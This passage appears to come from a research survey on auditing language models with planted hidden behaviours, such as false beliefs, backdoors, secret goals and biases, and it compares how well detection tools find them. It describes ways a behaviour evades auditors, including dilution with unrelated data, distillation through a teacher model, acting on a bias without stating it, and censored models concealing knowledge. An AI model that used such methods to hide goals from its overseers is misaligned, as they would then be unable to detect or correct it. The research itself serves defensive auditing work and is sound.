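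The study covers 33 test models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. A language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

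With ADL and five prompts, the agent scored at least 2 on 91 per cent of the models. With ADL and no prompts, it did so on 82 per cent. The best agent without ADL did so on 39 per cent, although it could send 50 prompts. With a weaker language model as the agent, the success rate was 97 per cent with ADL and at most 12 per cent without it. This suggests that the evidence from ADL was easy to interpret.

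For a false fact, a grade of 2 requires only the rough subject, so "the model was trained on baking" would pass without any mention of the wrong temperature. The headline result is therefore about finding the subject of the training data, which is easier than identifying the planted belief. The ADL agent reached a grade of 4 or more on 30 per cent of the models, while the best agent without ADL almost never did. Like AuditBench, the task does not measure false alarms.

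Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking all the time. They tested this by undoing the shift. Let **h** be the fine-tuned model's activation, **h**₀ the original model's, and **P** the projection onto the average difference. They replaced **h** with

**h** + **P**(**h**₀ − **h**)

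which restores the original value along that one direction and leaves the rest alone. In all three models they examined, the change made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse. In two of the three it made predictions on ordinary web text better, as overfitting would predict. The exception, Gemma 3 1B, had drifted so far from its original that restoring almost any direction disrupted it.

### Diluting the planted documents

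If narrow data causes the trace, adding unrelated data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 samples of web text, which reduced the documents' share of the training data from 100 to 33 per cent. They averaged the results over several false facts in each of three small models.

Adding only a tenth as much web text as planted documents weakened the trace substantially. When the two were mixed in equal parts, no agent's average grade was above 2. With twice as much web text as planted documents, steered text was hardly closer to the training data than ordinary answers were, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. Part of this drop in similarity may be an artifact of the comparison, because the training data also became more varied. The agents' grades don't depend on that comparison.

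The researchers also measured how firmly each model held the false belief. Their score averages results from a multiple-choice test, open questions, and a task in which the model reads a true and a false account and judges which is more plausible. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text removed the trace but also weakened the belief. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded as the researchers added web text, and the belief declined much less.

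Llama's results fit an ordinary dose-response curve, but Qwen's and Gemma's do not. In those two models, most of the auditors' evidence disappeared while most of the belief remained, so a weak trace did not indicate a weak belief.

Distance from the original model doesn't explain the results either. The most diluted models trained for three times as many steps as the undiluted ones, which moved them further from the original. Yet undoing the average shift harmed their predictions on the planted documents only about half as much.

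The experiment suggests that learning and detection depend on different measures of dose. The poisoning studies found that whether a model learns a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. For ADL, the share matters a great deal, even when the number is constant. A researcher could therefore make a planted belief much harder for ADL to find by adding other training data. However, a later study found that dilution had no consistent effect.

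Sheshadri and colleagues mixed planted and ordinary conversations in equal parts for AuditBench's transcript models. The ADL agents failed at that ratio, and it may be one reason white-box tools did so poorly on those models. The comparison is loose because AuditBench used conversations instead of web text and its tools did not subtract the original model's activations.

### Fewer documents and broader training

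Minder and colleagues also lowered the dose in the more obvious way, by training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer planted documents for two false facts. Both the trace and the belief became much weaker, as the dose-response argument predicts. But Qwen3 1.7B is one of the two models in which dilution separated the trace from the belief. Whether ADL passes a dose-response test on this model therefore depends on how researchers lower the dose.

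They ran a similar check on models trained to give harmful advice, this time adding unrelated conversations. The trace weakened, but the ADL agent still did better than the best agent without ADL. The models remained harmful, and the subject of the advice affected how harmful they were far more than the added conversations did. Financial advice produced the most harmful models and medical advice the least harmful.

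| Change in training | Planted behaviour | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer planted documents, Qwen3 1.7B | Weaker | Much weaker |
| Web text added, Llama 3.2 1B | Weaker | Gone at the smallest addition |
| Web text added, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B | Slightly weaker | Faded as more was added |
| Conversations added, harmful-advice models | Little changed | Weaker, but still useful to the agent |

Minder and colleagues tried to remove the trace directly. They repeated the fine-tuning while deleting the average-difference directions from the middle layer's activations, so that the model could not use them there. This shrank the trace only modestly.

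Turning a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant changes it a great deal, but Minder and colleagues found almost nothing when they applied ADL to three pairs of base and chat models. The relevant tokens and the steered text were no closer to typical chat data than the baselines were. The one apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B, such as "on this basis", which may have nothing to do with chat. The developers' training data was not available, so the researchers compared the results with a public chat dataset.

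They then subtracted the base model's activations from those of a chat model with a planted false fact, so the difference included the effects of all the chat training as well as the planted documents. The agent still identified the subject about as well as before, although the trace was somewhat weaker. ADL evidently responds much more to how uniform the training data is than to how much the model has changed.

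The researchers examined models that other developers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. This training was of intermediate breadth and left a trace of intermediate strength. The trace was faint, but an agent given only the ADL results described the training better than an agent with 50 prompts and no ADL. Most of this advantage disappeared when the ADL agent could also send five prompts. That agent often named the right subject at first, then got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to the model, because it could send only text.

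These results led Minder and colleagues to warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to audit. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the planted behaviour. A model that fails this check cannot serve as a positive control.

### What later work adds

*Diff Mining* (2026) tests a second tool over the same range of dilution. The tool compares the two models' output scores rather than their activations, and looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. Minder and colleagues had noticed that relevant tokens became more common in later layers, which suggested that the outputs would be informative. The new tool found significantly more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, from no web text to twice as much web text as planted data, and agents that used it also did better at every ratio. ADL therefore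 missed some detectable signs of the planted behaviour in diluted models, so its falling curve partly reflects the limits of the tool.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies a modified version of ADL to backdoors, passing the average difference through the Jacobian lens as well as the logit lens.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) provides evidence on whether detection improves with the size of the weight change. A language-model agent received the weights of two small models as plain text and knew that one model was poisoned. It could not run the models or execute code. The agent chose correctly in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were part of the model's main training. It did worse when the poisoned model was made by briefly training the clean one further, which changed every weight only slightly. These results are consistent with detection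 improving as the weight change grows, but the timing of the poisoning also differed. Agents in these tests could often identify the suspicious model without being able to say what it would do.

A measured signal can predict detection well in at least one neighbouring field. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* estimates in advance how strongly leaked test questions will affect an audit's statistic, and those estimates accounted for 83 to 98 per cent of the variation in how often later audits succeeded. The closest parallel in work on planted behaviours is the "toxic persona" feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that the feature's activity also tracked misalignment scores as further training made harmful models behave well again. The feature's activity is therefore a promising measure of a behaviour's strength, but the result does not show how often an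 auditor would notice the feature without knowing which one to watch.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained one behaviour into language models at several measured expression rates, with several models and matched clean controls at each rate, and counted how often an auditor names the behaviour. Such a study would do for audits of language models what Lukas and Kerschbaum did for backdoored image classifiers. The dilution experiments come closest, but they vary the mix of training data and don't directly set the strength of the resulting belief. Even the results of a full study might apply to only one training method, since Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between test models after controlling for how strongly each one showed its behaviour.

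## Experiments that hold strength fixed and vary the training

If expression rate determined detection, two models that show a behaviour equally often would be equally easy to audit. This can't be tested with AuditBench, because its models differ in strength as well as in training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues planted the same behaviours using seven methods, adjusted the training until each version showed its behaviour about equally often, and compared how much several tools revealed.

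### Matching the expression rate

The three behaviours were a preference for Italian food, a fixation on submarines in military contexts, and eight false beliefs about baking cakes. In the first method, integrated training, the researchers altered or added up to 2.5 per cent of the data for OLMo2-1B's own preference training and reran that stage. The other six methods started from the finished model and used preference training (DPO), transcript training or synthetic-document training, each either with planted examples alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The researchers adapted all seven methods to Gemma 3 1B and repeated some of the training with reordered or newly generated data, for a total of 61 models.

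To match the models' expression rates, they adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the main comparison, all but two models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's rate. The exceptions were two OLMo baking models trained on synthetic documents, which had rates of 23 and 24 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the integrated model.

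Four models expressed the Italian preference at similar rates, between 11 and 15 per cent, but the number of training examples used to plant it differed twentyfold. Three were made by training the finished OLMo model, without mixing in other data, on 224 synthetic documents, 1,632 transcripts or 2,560 preference pairs. The fourth, the integrated version, used about 4,500 rewritten pairs.

Strength is matched only loosely for rare behaviours. Among the OLMo models with the Italian preference, expression rates ranged from 9.2 to 14.5 per cent, so the highest rate was more than one and a half times the lowest.

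Models can also match on relevant prompts but differ on others. The researchers therefore checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts (0.14 per cent on average). They also had a language model look for the behaviour in ordinary answers, without white-box tools. The language model found almost nothing in most models, but it often identified the submarine fixation in OLMo models trained on synthetic documents. The researchers left all submarine models trained on synthetic documents out of the main comparison.

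### Equal strength, unequal readability

The logit lens shows the spread in the most detail. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between each test model's activations and a reference model's, then added up the probabilities of the tokens that a judge linked to the behaviour. In each cell below, the first figure is the OLMo model's expression rate and the second is its best lens score from three layers.

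| Training method | Baking facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30.6% / 0.2% | 11.5% / 2.4% | 80.5% / 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 29.7% / 0.03% | 12.9% / 1.9% | 77.5% / 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 28.5% / 0.07% | 14.5% / 0.9% | 74.9% / 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 29.0% / 0.01% | 9.2% / 0.1% | 76.6% / 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 30.6% / 0.04% | 11.3% / 0.1% | 75.2% / 68.7% |
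| Documents, mixed | 24.4% / 2.1% | 14.0% / 0.1% | Left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4% / 2.4% | 11.5% / 0.04% | Left out |

Among the submarine models, the highest lens score was 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentioned submarines most often had the lowest score. Among the baking models, the two that showed the behaviour least had by far the highest scores. Many of the smallest scores could be noise, so the ratios between them mean little, but expression rate clearly does not explain the large differences.

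With activation oracles, the auditor identified the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of cases on average across the directly trained models, but in only 10.8 per cent for the integrated ones. For every behaviour and both base models, the integrated version was the least or second least readable with activation oracles and with steering. An apparent exception is the integrated Italian-food model, which had the highest logit-lens score of its group, but that score comes from the middle layer, where the researchers report that Italian-food scores did not rise above noise.

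The Jacobian lens largely agreed with the logit lens, partly because the two are identical at the last layer. Sparse autoencoders revealed almost nothing on unrelated prompts. Only one of the 12 Gemma models tested scored above the noise level, and the margin was small.

When a reference model was available, activation oracles gave very different results for Italian-food models trained in different ways, but without one the results were roughly the same for every training method. A researcher who tested only without a reference model might have concluded that the training method hardly matters.

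The ranking of methods also depended on the behaviour (see the table) and on the base model. The rankings on OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but substantially different for baking. Submarine models trained on wholly synthetic data were less readable than those trained on adapted conversations, although the researchers had matched their expression rates too.

Random variation in training could also explain these results, so the researchers trained the OLMo baking models on the same data in three different orders, and scores barely changed. This is only partly reassuring, because most tools scored poorly on these models, which left little room for scores to differ.

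Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied the expression rate within a behaviour. Behaviours with higher expression rates tended to be more readable, but the subject of the behaviour could explain this. However, they describe the baking models as generally hard to read, even though these models showed their behaviour more than twice as often as the Italian-food models. The study therefore shows that strength is not the only influence on detection, but it does not measure how much strength matters. The researchers suggest training each behaviour at several matched levels to measure this.

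### Distilled test models

The least readable models in the study learned their behaviour from other test models through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers written by a "teacher" model. Szablewski and colleagues had each teacher answer prompts about its subject, then trained a clean model of the other type on the answers, so Gemma learned from OLMo and vice versa. They used different types to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up traits from seemingly unrelated data. They chose when to stop training each student so that its expression rate would match its teacher's.

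They trained 96 students and reported results for 87, leaving out eight taught by the excluded submarine models and one that wrote incoherently. With activation oracles, the auditor identified the behaviour in students of trained teachers 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for directly trained models. The average fell for every behaviour and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points.

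The teacher's own training made a large difference to detection in its students, which averaged 5.6 per cent for DPO teachers, 21.7 per cent for synthetic-document teachers and 28.9 per cent for transcript teachers. All the students learned from transcripts, so these differences probably come from the text of the teachers' answers.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student's training data shows the behaviour only in its teacher's ordinary prose. Students may also be harder to read because the researchers did not select answers that showed the behaviour. An Italian-food teacher favours Italian dishes in about one answer in eight, so most of its student's training examples did not show the planted behaviour.

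A further group of students complicates both explanations. Their teachers were ordinary models instructed to show the behaviour, and most of these teachers showed it about as often as the trained ones. Yet their students were among the easiest to read. Some of them also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, up to 3.2 per cent of the time, and some were easy to identify from their answers alone. Their results may therefore reflect weaker control over where the behaviour appeared.

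Distillation produces a difficult test with little compute. Students of teachers that had undergone DPO after their normal training were even less readable than integrated models, at 6.0 against 10.8 per cent. Integrated training took about four hours on four high-end processors, compared with about half an hour on one for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why dilution gave mixed results

Minder and colleagues found that dilution reliably weakened the trace, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, dilution substantially reduced detection in two, increased it in two and made little difference in four. Results for the students were equally mixed. Adding unrelated prompts lowered detection by 17.4 percentage points for students of transcript teachers and raised it by 9.8 points for students of synthetic-document teachers.

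Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents at 40,000 and let the strength of the belief fall, whereas Szablewski and colleagues changed the training to keep the expression rate roughly constant. For the Italian preference, the diluted synthetic-document model was trained on 576 planted documents instead of 224, at twice the learning rate. The extra training may have restored some of the trace that dilution removed.

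Weaker beliefs explain only part of the earlier result. The scale of training also differed, since none of the synthetic-document models in the Lottery study trained on more than 1,440 samples.

The tools differed as well, and measurements in *How to train your model organism* suggest that this matters. The paper applied one part of the activation difference lens to 19 of the OLMo models. In four of the undiluted models, more than 1 per cent of the returned tokens were relevant to the planted behaviour. The table compares these four models with their diluted counterparts.

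| Planted behaviour and method | Relevant tokens, undiluted | Relevant tokens, diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Baking facts, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0% |
| Submarines, transcripts | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Three of the four traces almost disappeared, as Minder and colleagues would have predicted. The strongest trace did not weaken, although it came from false facts in synthetic documents, the kind of planting they had studied. Dilution may hide a behaviour from one tool but not another, so researchers cannot assume that it makes a test model harder to audit.

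### Checking what else the training changed

Two models can show a planted behaviour equally often but differ greatly in the other effects of their training. *How to train your model organism* proposes comparing each test model with the model it was trained from, using three groups of checks.

The first group measures whether the behaviour appears when it should and stays absent when the researchers remove its trigger. The second measures how much ability the model retains, including general knowledge on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the quality of chat answers on MT-Bench. The third measures how natural the model's output is. A judge sees worked solutions to maths problems by the test model and the original, then guesses which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right only half the time, the judge cannot tell the two models apart. The researchers also count relevant tokens in the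 activation difference, as in the table above.

They applied these checks to 80 of Pando's car-buying models. Chat quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original Gemma's, and the judge recognised the models' solutions about 77 per cent of the time. They then planted the same 80 rules using DPO, to the same standard of accuracy. Chat quality rose to between 92 and 95 per cent of the original's, depending on the complexity of the rule, and the judge's accuracy fell to between 53 and 58 per cent. The original training had therefore done more damage than planting the rules required.

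Diluting the training data with chat examples also made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons on a new set of medical models. One chat dataset contained many formatted lists, and models trained with it wrote 11.1 per cent of their reasoning in bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original. Even without dilution, almost no relevant tokens appeared in these models' activation differences, so there was almost nothing for dilution to remove. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to.

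### Whether models closer to their base are easier to read

In the reanalysis of 19 OLMo models from the Lottery study, the logit lens applied without a reference model revealed more about the training of models that had changed less. After adjusting for the behaviour, lens scores correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with the naturalness of written reasoning.

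The result did not extend to activation oracles, whose correlations with these three measures were all slightly negative and statistically unclear. It also did not hold for the logit lens when the researchers subtracted a reference model's activations. The training method explains most of the correlation. After adjustment for the behaviour, a randomly chosen DPO model beat a randomly chosen fine-tuned one 90 per cent of the time on general knowledge and 96 per cent on the lens score. DPO may have preserved ability and made the behaviour more readable for separate reasons.

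The lens scores also may not have measured the behaviour. For the submarine models, relevant tokens received between 0.016 and 0.087 per cent of the probability. Szablewski and colleagues had found that middle-layer scores without a reference model never rose above noise. The most frequent token that the judge counted as relevant was "/sub", and another was "/nav". Both look more like fragments of web-page code than references to submarines or navies.

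The retrained Pando models are better evidence of a positive link between general ability and the logit lens's success, because both models in each pair follow the same rule. The four checks of ability and naturalness explained 25 per cent of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the rule's depth explained. The researchers found no reliable link for most of the other eight methods. Circuit tracing appeared to be an exception, but its result depended heavily on individual models.

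In one pair where the lens improved, for example, the planted rule depended mainly on a car's brand and usually rejected BMWs. On six BMWs that the model rejected, "BMW" appeared 13 times among the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens before retraining and 64 times afterwards. An auditor using the original model's output usually guessed a rule about price alone. With the retrained model's output, it usually recognised that both brand and price mattered, and its accuracy rose from 56 to 76 per cent.

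### An audit of 163 clinical models

The researchers next planted biases that a medical model might learn from its training data. One made Llama 3.1 8B choose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third low doses for Asian patients. They trained 603 candidates and kept the 163 that showed their bias often enough in the targeted patients and rarely in others.

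An investigator agent saw ten of a model's answers, three of them biased, and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. In some runs it could also use the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or honesty steering. A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The agent could report that a model was unbiased, but every audited model had a planted bias, so the audit did not measure false alarms.

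The agent did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. This does not match the order of their expression rates. Across the DPO training runs, gender models chose the biased answer on 86 per cent of relevant questions, compared with 65 per cent for race and 63 per cent for age. The order does match how often the models mentioned the patient's characteristic as a reason:

| Bias | Biased answers in which the reasoning used the characteristic |
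|---|---|
| Race | 79% |
| Gender | 44% |
| Age | 9% |

Across the 163 models, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the agent's score without white-box tools. Much of that correlation could come from differences between the three biases, so it is weaker evidence for comparing two models with the same bias. But it suggests that expression rate leaves out something an auditor depends on, since a model can act on a bias constantly without ever giving it as its reason.

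White-box tools helped with the race bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. In one case, a steered model mentioned lithium although the patient was taking a different drug. The agent suspected a bias towards lithium and never tested whether the patient's age affected the model's answers. Its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

Staying close to the original model did not make a bias consistently easier or harder to find. Better chat quality was correlated with fewer relevant tokens in the Jacobian lens for the age and gender biases, but with more for the race bias. These correlations were also much weaker for the final audit than for the raw evidence. Eight of the 30 correlations between the checks and what the lens or the model's reasoning revealed remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, compared with only one of the 60 correlations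 between the checks and the agent's score.

### How artificial training can flatter or handicap a tool

In *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum describe two effects of training on a narrow set of examples that could bias a test in opposite directions. The training can make the planted subject too prominent in the model's activations. It also leaves most of the model's other behaviour unconstrained, so the model can become unusual or degraded in ways nobody intended.

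Slocum encountered the first problem when planting false facts for auditing experiments. The models sometimes brought up the facts in loosely related conversations. This made the models too easy to audit, so a tool tested on them would look better than it is.

Damage to a model's other abilities can make a tool look worse, as it did for the logit lens on the BMW rule. It can also distort a comparison by weakening the method the tool is compared with. Some of the original Pando models had learned to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reason when the researchers tried to elicit one. On such models, a white-box tool has an advantage that it might not have on an ordinary chatbot. Across the 80 retrained models, however, recovered chat ability did not predict any improvement in prefilling, so this distortion may not have affected the average result.

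Cloud and Slocum also give reasons not to dismiss narrowly trained models. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so some deployed models have the same peculiarities. A model that was really scheming might also keep its aims active in unrelated conversations, which would make an unusually prominent behaviour realistic. Whether a test model is too easy therefore depends partly on the kind of hidden behaviour the auditor expects to find.

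### Merging as an adjustable dose

The researchers behind the clinical models reduced the side effects of training by merging each trained model with its original. If *W*₀ is the original weights and *W*₁ the trained ones, the merged weights are

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *q**W*₁

A ratio *q* of 1 gives the fully trained model, and a ratio of 0 gives the original. If training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.520, a ratio of 0.8 sets it to 0.516. With a low-rank adapter, this means multiplying the adapter's effect by *q*, so the researchers can make weaker versions without retraining. The dose here is the size of the weight change, which is exactly proportional to *q*.

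The behaviour did not fall in proportion to the ratio. The fully trained age-bias model chose aggressive treatment on 72 per cent of relevant questions. At ratios of 0.9 and 0.8, the rate was still between 74 and 76 per cent, but at 0.6 or less it fell below the required 60 per cent. These measurements are coarse because the test had only 50 relevant questions, so two answers change the rate by 4 points. The drop also came at different ratios for different biases. For race and gender, the behaviour had barely weakened when the ratio reached 0.6.

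Medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as the ratio fell. Over the range tested, the age-bias model's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the original model's.

Merging at different ratios could produce the graded series of models that studies of planted behaviours have lacked. As the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, the weight change shrinks by a fifth while the behaviour stays about the same. If a tool's detection rate fell over that range, the tool would probably be responding to the size of the weight change rather than to how often the model shows the behaviour. Below 0.8, the model shows the behaviour less often, so researchers could test whether detection falls too, without changing the training data.

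*How to train your model organism* tracks only behaviour, ability and naturalness across these ratios. Of the 163 models in the audit, 58 were merged, but the paper does not break down the agent's success by ratio. A series made this way would also be confounded, because the models with the weakest behaviour would also be closest to the original in every other respect. Researchers could check for this by training separate models to the same expression rates and auditing both sets.

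## Evidence from released test models and from ordinary models

Researchers can download published test models instead of training their own, but any side effect of the original training then carries over into each new study that uses them.

### Side effects in published test models

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, compares three sets of published test models with the models they came from. One set is AuditBench, another contains models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data, and the third contains models that play characters, such as a poetic or a mathematical one.

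The note uses three standard benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), instruction-following and the tendency to refuse harmless requests. It also measures how well each model predicts ordinary web text, and scores the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would get a lower coherence score.

Most of the test models did well on MMLU, the check researchers most often report, but they followed instructions less reliably and predicted web text less well than the original models. Almost all of them also had less coherent preferences, and none came close to its original on every measure.

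Most importantly for auditing, some models recite their training data. AuditBench's synthetic documents about PRISM-4 also name a fictitious laboratory. Given only the words "Imagine a world", one of the test models wrote about AI transparency and gave PRISM-4 as an example. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the synthetic-document models based on Qwen, without telling them that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2 per cent named the model or the laboratory. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41 per cent followed prompts unrelated to AI or technology. About half of those also described the planted behaviour as an established fact.

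These shares imply that about 3 per cent of all completions gave away the planted behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 completions would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these. Expression rate does not capture this leakage, because researchers measure it on prompts designed to bring the behaviour out. Two models with the same expression rate could therefore differ greatly in how much they leak.

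### How damaged the models are

Some of the Qwen models had also stopped reasoning properly before they answered. For the model that defers to users, the share of responses with correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100 to 56 per cent. One of AuditBench's creators replied to the note that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, using a chat format that didn't include it. The team had also made little use of the Qwen models, and its core results came from Llama.

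This reply probably explains the broken reasoning, but it does not address the leaks. Arcadia Alignment's 15.2 per cent figure comes from the Qwen models, so the rate in the Llama models may differ. The Llama models probably leak too, since scaffolded text completion worked so well on those trained on synthetic documents.

Another commenter thought that most of the evidence for damage was weak, because predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model and the drops in general knowledge were small and mostly affected models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny. Nobody would expect those models to answer exam questions plainly or follow instructions exactly. The commenter accepted that the preference score might reflect a real problem, but judged that overall the models were as good assistants as before, with planted traits "more salient than would be ideal" for testing audits.

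The critic's narrower complaint is more serious for anyone grading a tool. Slocum's models with planted false facts had the same problem, which made them too easy to audit.

### Finding a behaviour through memorised text

A tool can exploit these leaks directly. In another reply to Arcadia Alignment, a small team of independent researchers describes a method from its own 2026 paper. The test model first writes many completions from short openings. The method then ranks them by how much more surprising they are to a trusted reference model than to the test model, using perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is

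exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

so a text whose tokens each had a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Suppose that a sentence about PRISM-4's habit of flattering people has a perplexity of 40 for the reference model and 5 for the test model, while a sentence about boiling eggs has 6 and 5. The sentence about PRISM-4 goes to the top of the list.

For many published test models, including some with backdoors, completions that revealed the planted behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or 100. Some copied training examples word for word. On AuditBench, an auditor that could read the top-ranked completions had a reported average detection rate of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the best tool in the original study. The method identified the behaviour in nearly all of the models trained on synthetic documents.

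If the average weights both kinds of training equally, the rate for transcript models must be a little under 50 per cent. That is well above the roughly 31 per cent that scaffolded text completion achieved on them, so memorised conversations also seem to reveal planted behaviours. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the new method uses a reference model and text completion does not.

A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would not have been trained on thousands of documents describing its deception, so it would have no similar text to reproduce. A tool that works by recovering such text could score highly on AuditBench and still fail on that model. The team therefore suggests that developers of future test models check that the models resist this method.

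Leakage may also make a dose-response curve harder to interpret. If researchers strengthen a behaviour by training for longer, the model may also memorise more of the training text. Detection would then rise with dose even if the tool detected only the memorised text.

### A natural test with known answers

To show that a tool works beyond test models, researchers must have graded it on planted behaviours and established the truth about an ordinary model without relying on the tool. Few cases meet both conditions. Each of these involves only a handful of models, so none provides a detection rate for ordinary models in general.

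The most systematic case uses models that Chinese developers have trained to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights. The models sometimes answer questions on these subjects correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge they usually withhold.

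The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, using 10 to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To establish the correct answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from repeated responses by an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had a second model check each one. They then measured how many of these facts each method elicited.

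Several of the methods had already been tested on planted behaviours, so their results can be compared.

| Method | On planted behaviours | On the censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing text with no chat format | Best tool in AuditBench when scaffolded | Among the best |
| Prefilling the model's answer | Best in the study by Cywiński and colleagues; third in AuditBench when scaffolded | More true facts, but also more falsehoods from the smaller model |
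| Having the model write the user's message | Second in AuditBench when scaffolded | Worse than asking normally |
| Sparse autoencoder | Helped in some settings, little benefit in AuditBench | No evidence that it helped |

The top-ranked method in AuditBench also ranked first here, but the second-ranked method failed. When asked to write the user's next message, the smaller model usually stopped after a few words. The larger one also wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored. This method had also failed on the replicated hidden-objective model, so its success seems to depend on details of the model.

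Putting 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs before the question also worked well on the censored models, as did fine-tuning them on examples of honesty unrelated to China. With ten responses to each question, the smaller model revealed 26 per cent of the facts without honesty training and 73 per cent with it. Plain text continuation and the 16 examples also substantially increased the number of true facts given by three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1.

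Filling the context with unrelated chat or fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also made answers more truthful, so these methods may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. If so, the results may not hold for a model whose concealment is harder to disrupt.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting false answers. They showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Probes on the activations did about as well for the smaller model and worse for the larger one. The white-box method did not outperform a well-phrased question, as was also the case on the Pando models that gave faithful explanations.

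This test is easier than an AuditBench audit in one respect, because the questions already name the censored subjects. It measures how well a method extracts a known kind of secret, not whether an auditor would have discovered the censorship.

### Checking a tool's findings by counting

Model diffing can reveal differences that nobody was looking for, and some of these are easy to verify. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. The first has a language model describe how two answers to the same prompt differ, then groups similar descriptions. The second passes both answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are more active on one model's answers.

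Both methods were first tried on two test models, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected that it gave harmful advice, although a judge saw the difference on only 3.4 per cent of new prompts. The other had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, and instead reported side effects such as shorter and less detailed answers.

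The researchers then compared two versions of an ordinary commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods reported that the newer version used more tables, and a simple count of table formatting confirmed this. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The share with equations also rose, from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent, but only the autoencoder method reported that explicitly.

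The two methods were about as accurate as each other on the test models and also on Gemini, so their relative performance carried over in this small comparison. But counting can only confirm a method's findings, so the Gemini comparison, unlike the test with the gender assumption, doesn't show what both methods missed.

### Checking against published training data

A few developers publish their training data, which allows a stronger check. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for new behaviours in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. For each matrix, they split the difference Δ*W* into a sum of simple parts,

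Δ*W* = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

with the largest σ first. The first few directions **u** are those in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. Their tool, WeightWatch, takes 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer and tracks how closely the model's activations line up with them. An input that falls outside the range seen so far raises an alarm.

Across nine ways of planting a backdoor, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses in which the trigger was present and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. On three models trained to forget a subject, such as the Harry Potter books, it detected between 36 and 95 per cent of questions about that subject.

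The researchers then applied the tool to ordinary chat versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. From the directions, they identified several things the developers had apparently emphasised, including mathematical problem-solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They found relevant examples in OLMo's public training data. The activation difference lens had revealed almost nothing about ordinary chat training, so the weights can be informative even when the trace in average activations is weak.

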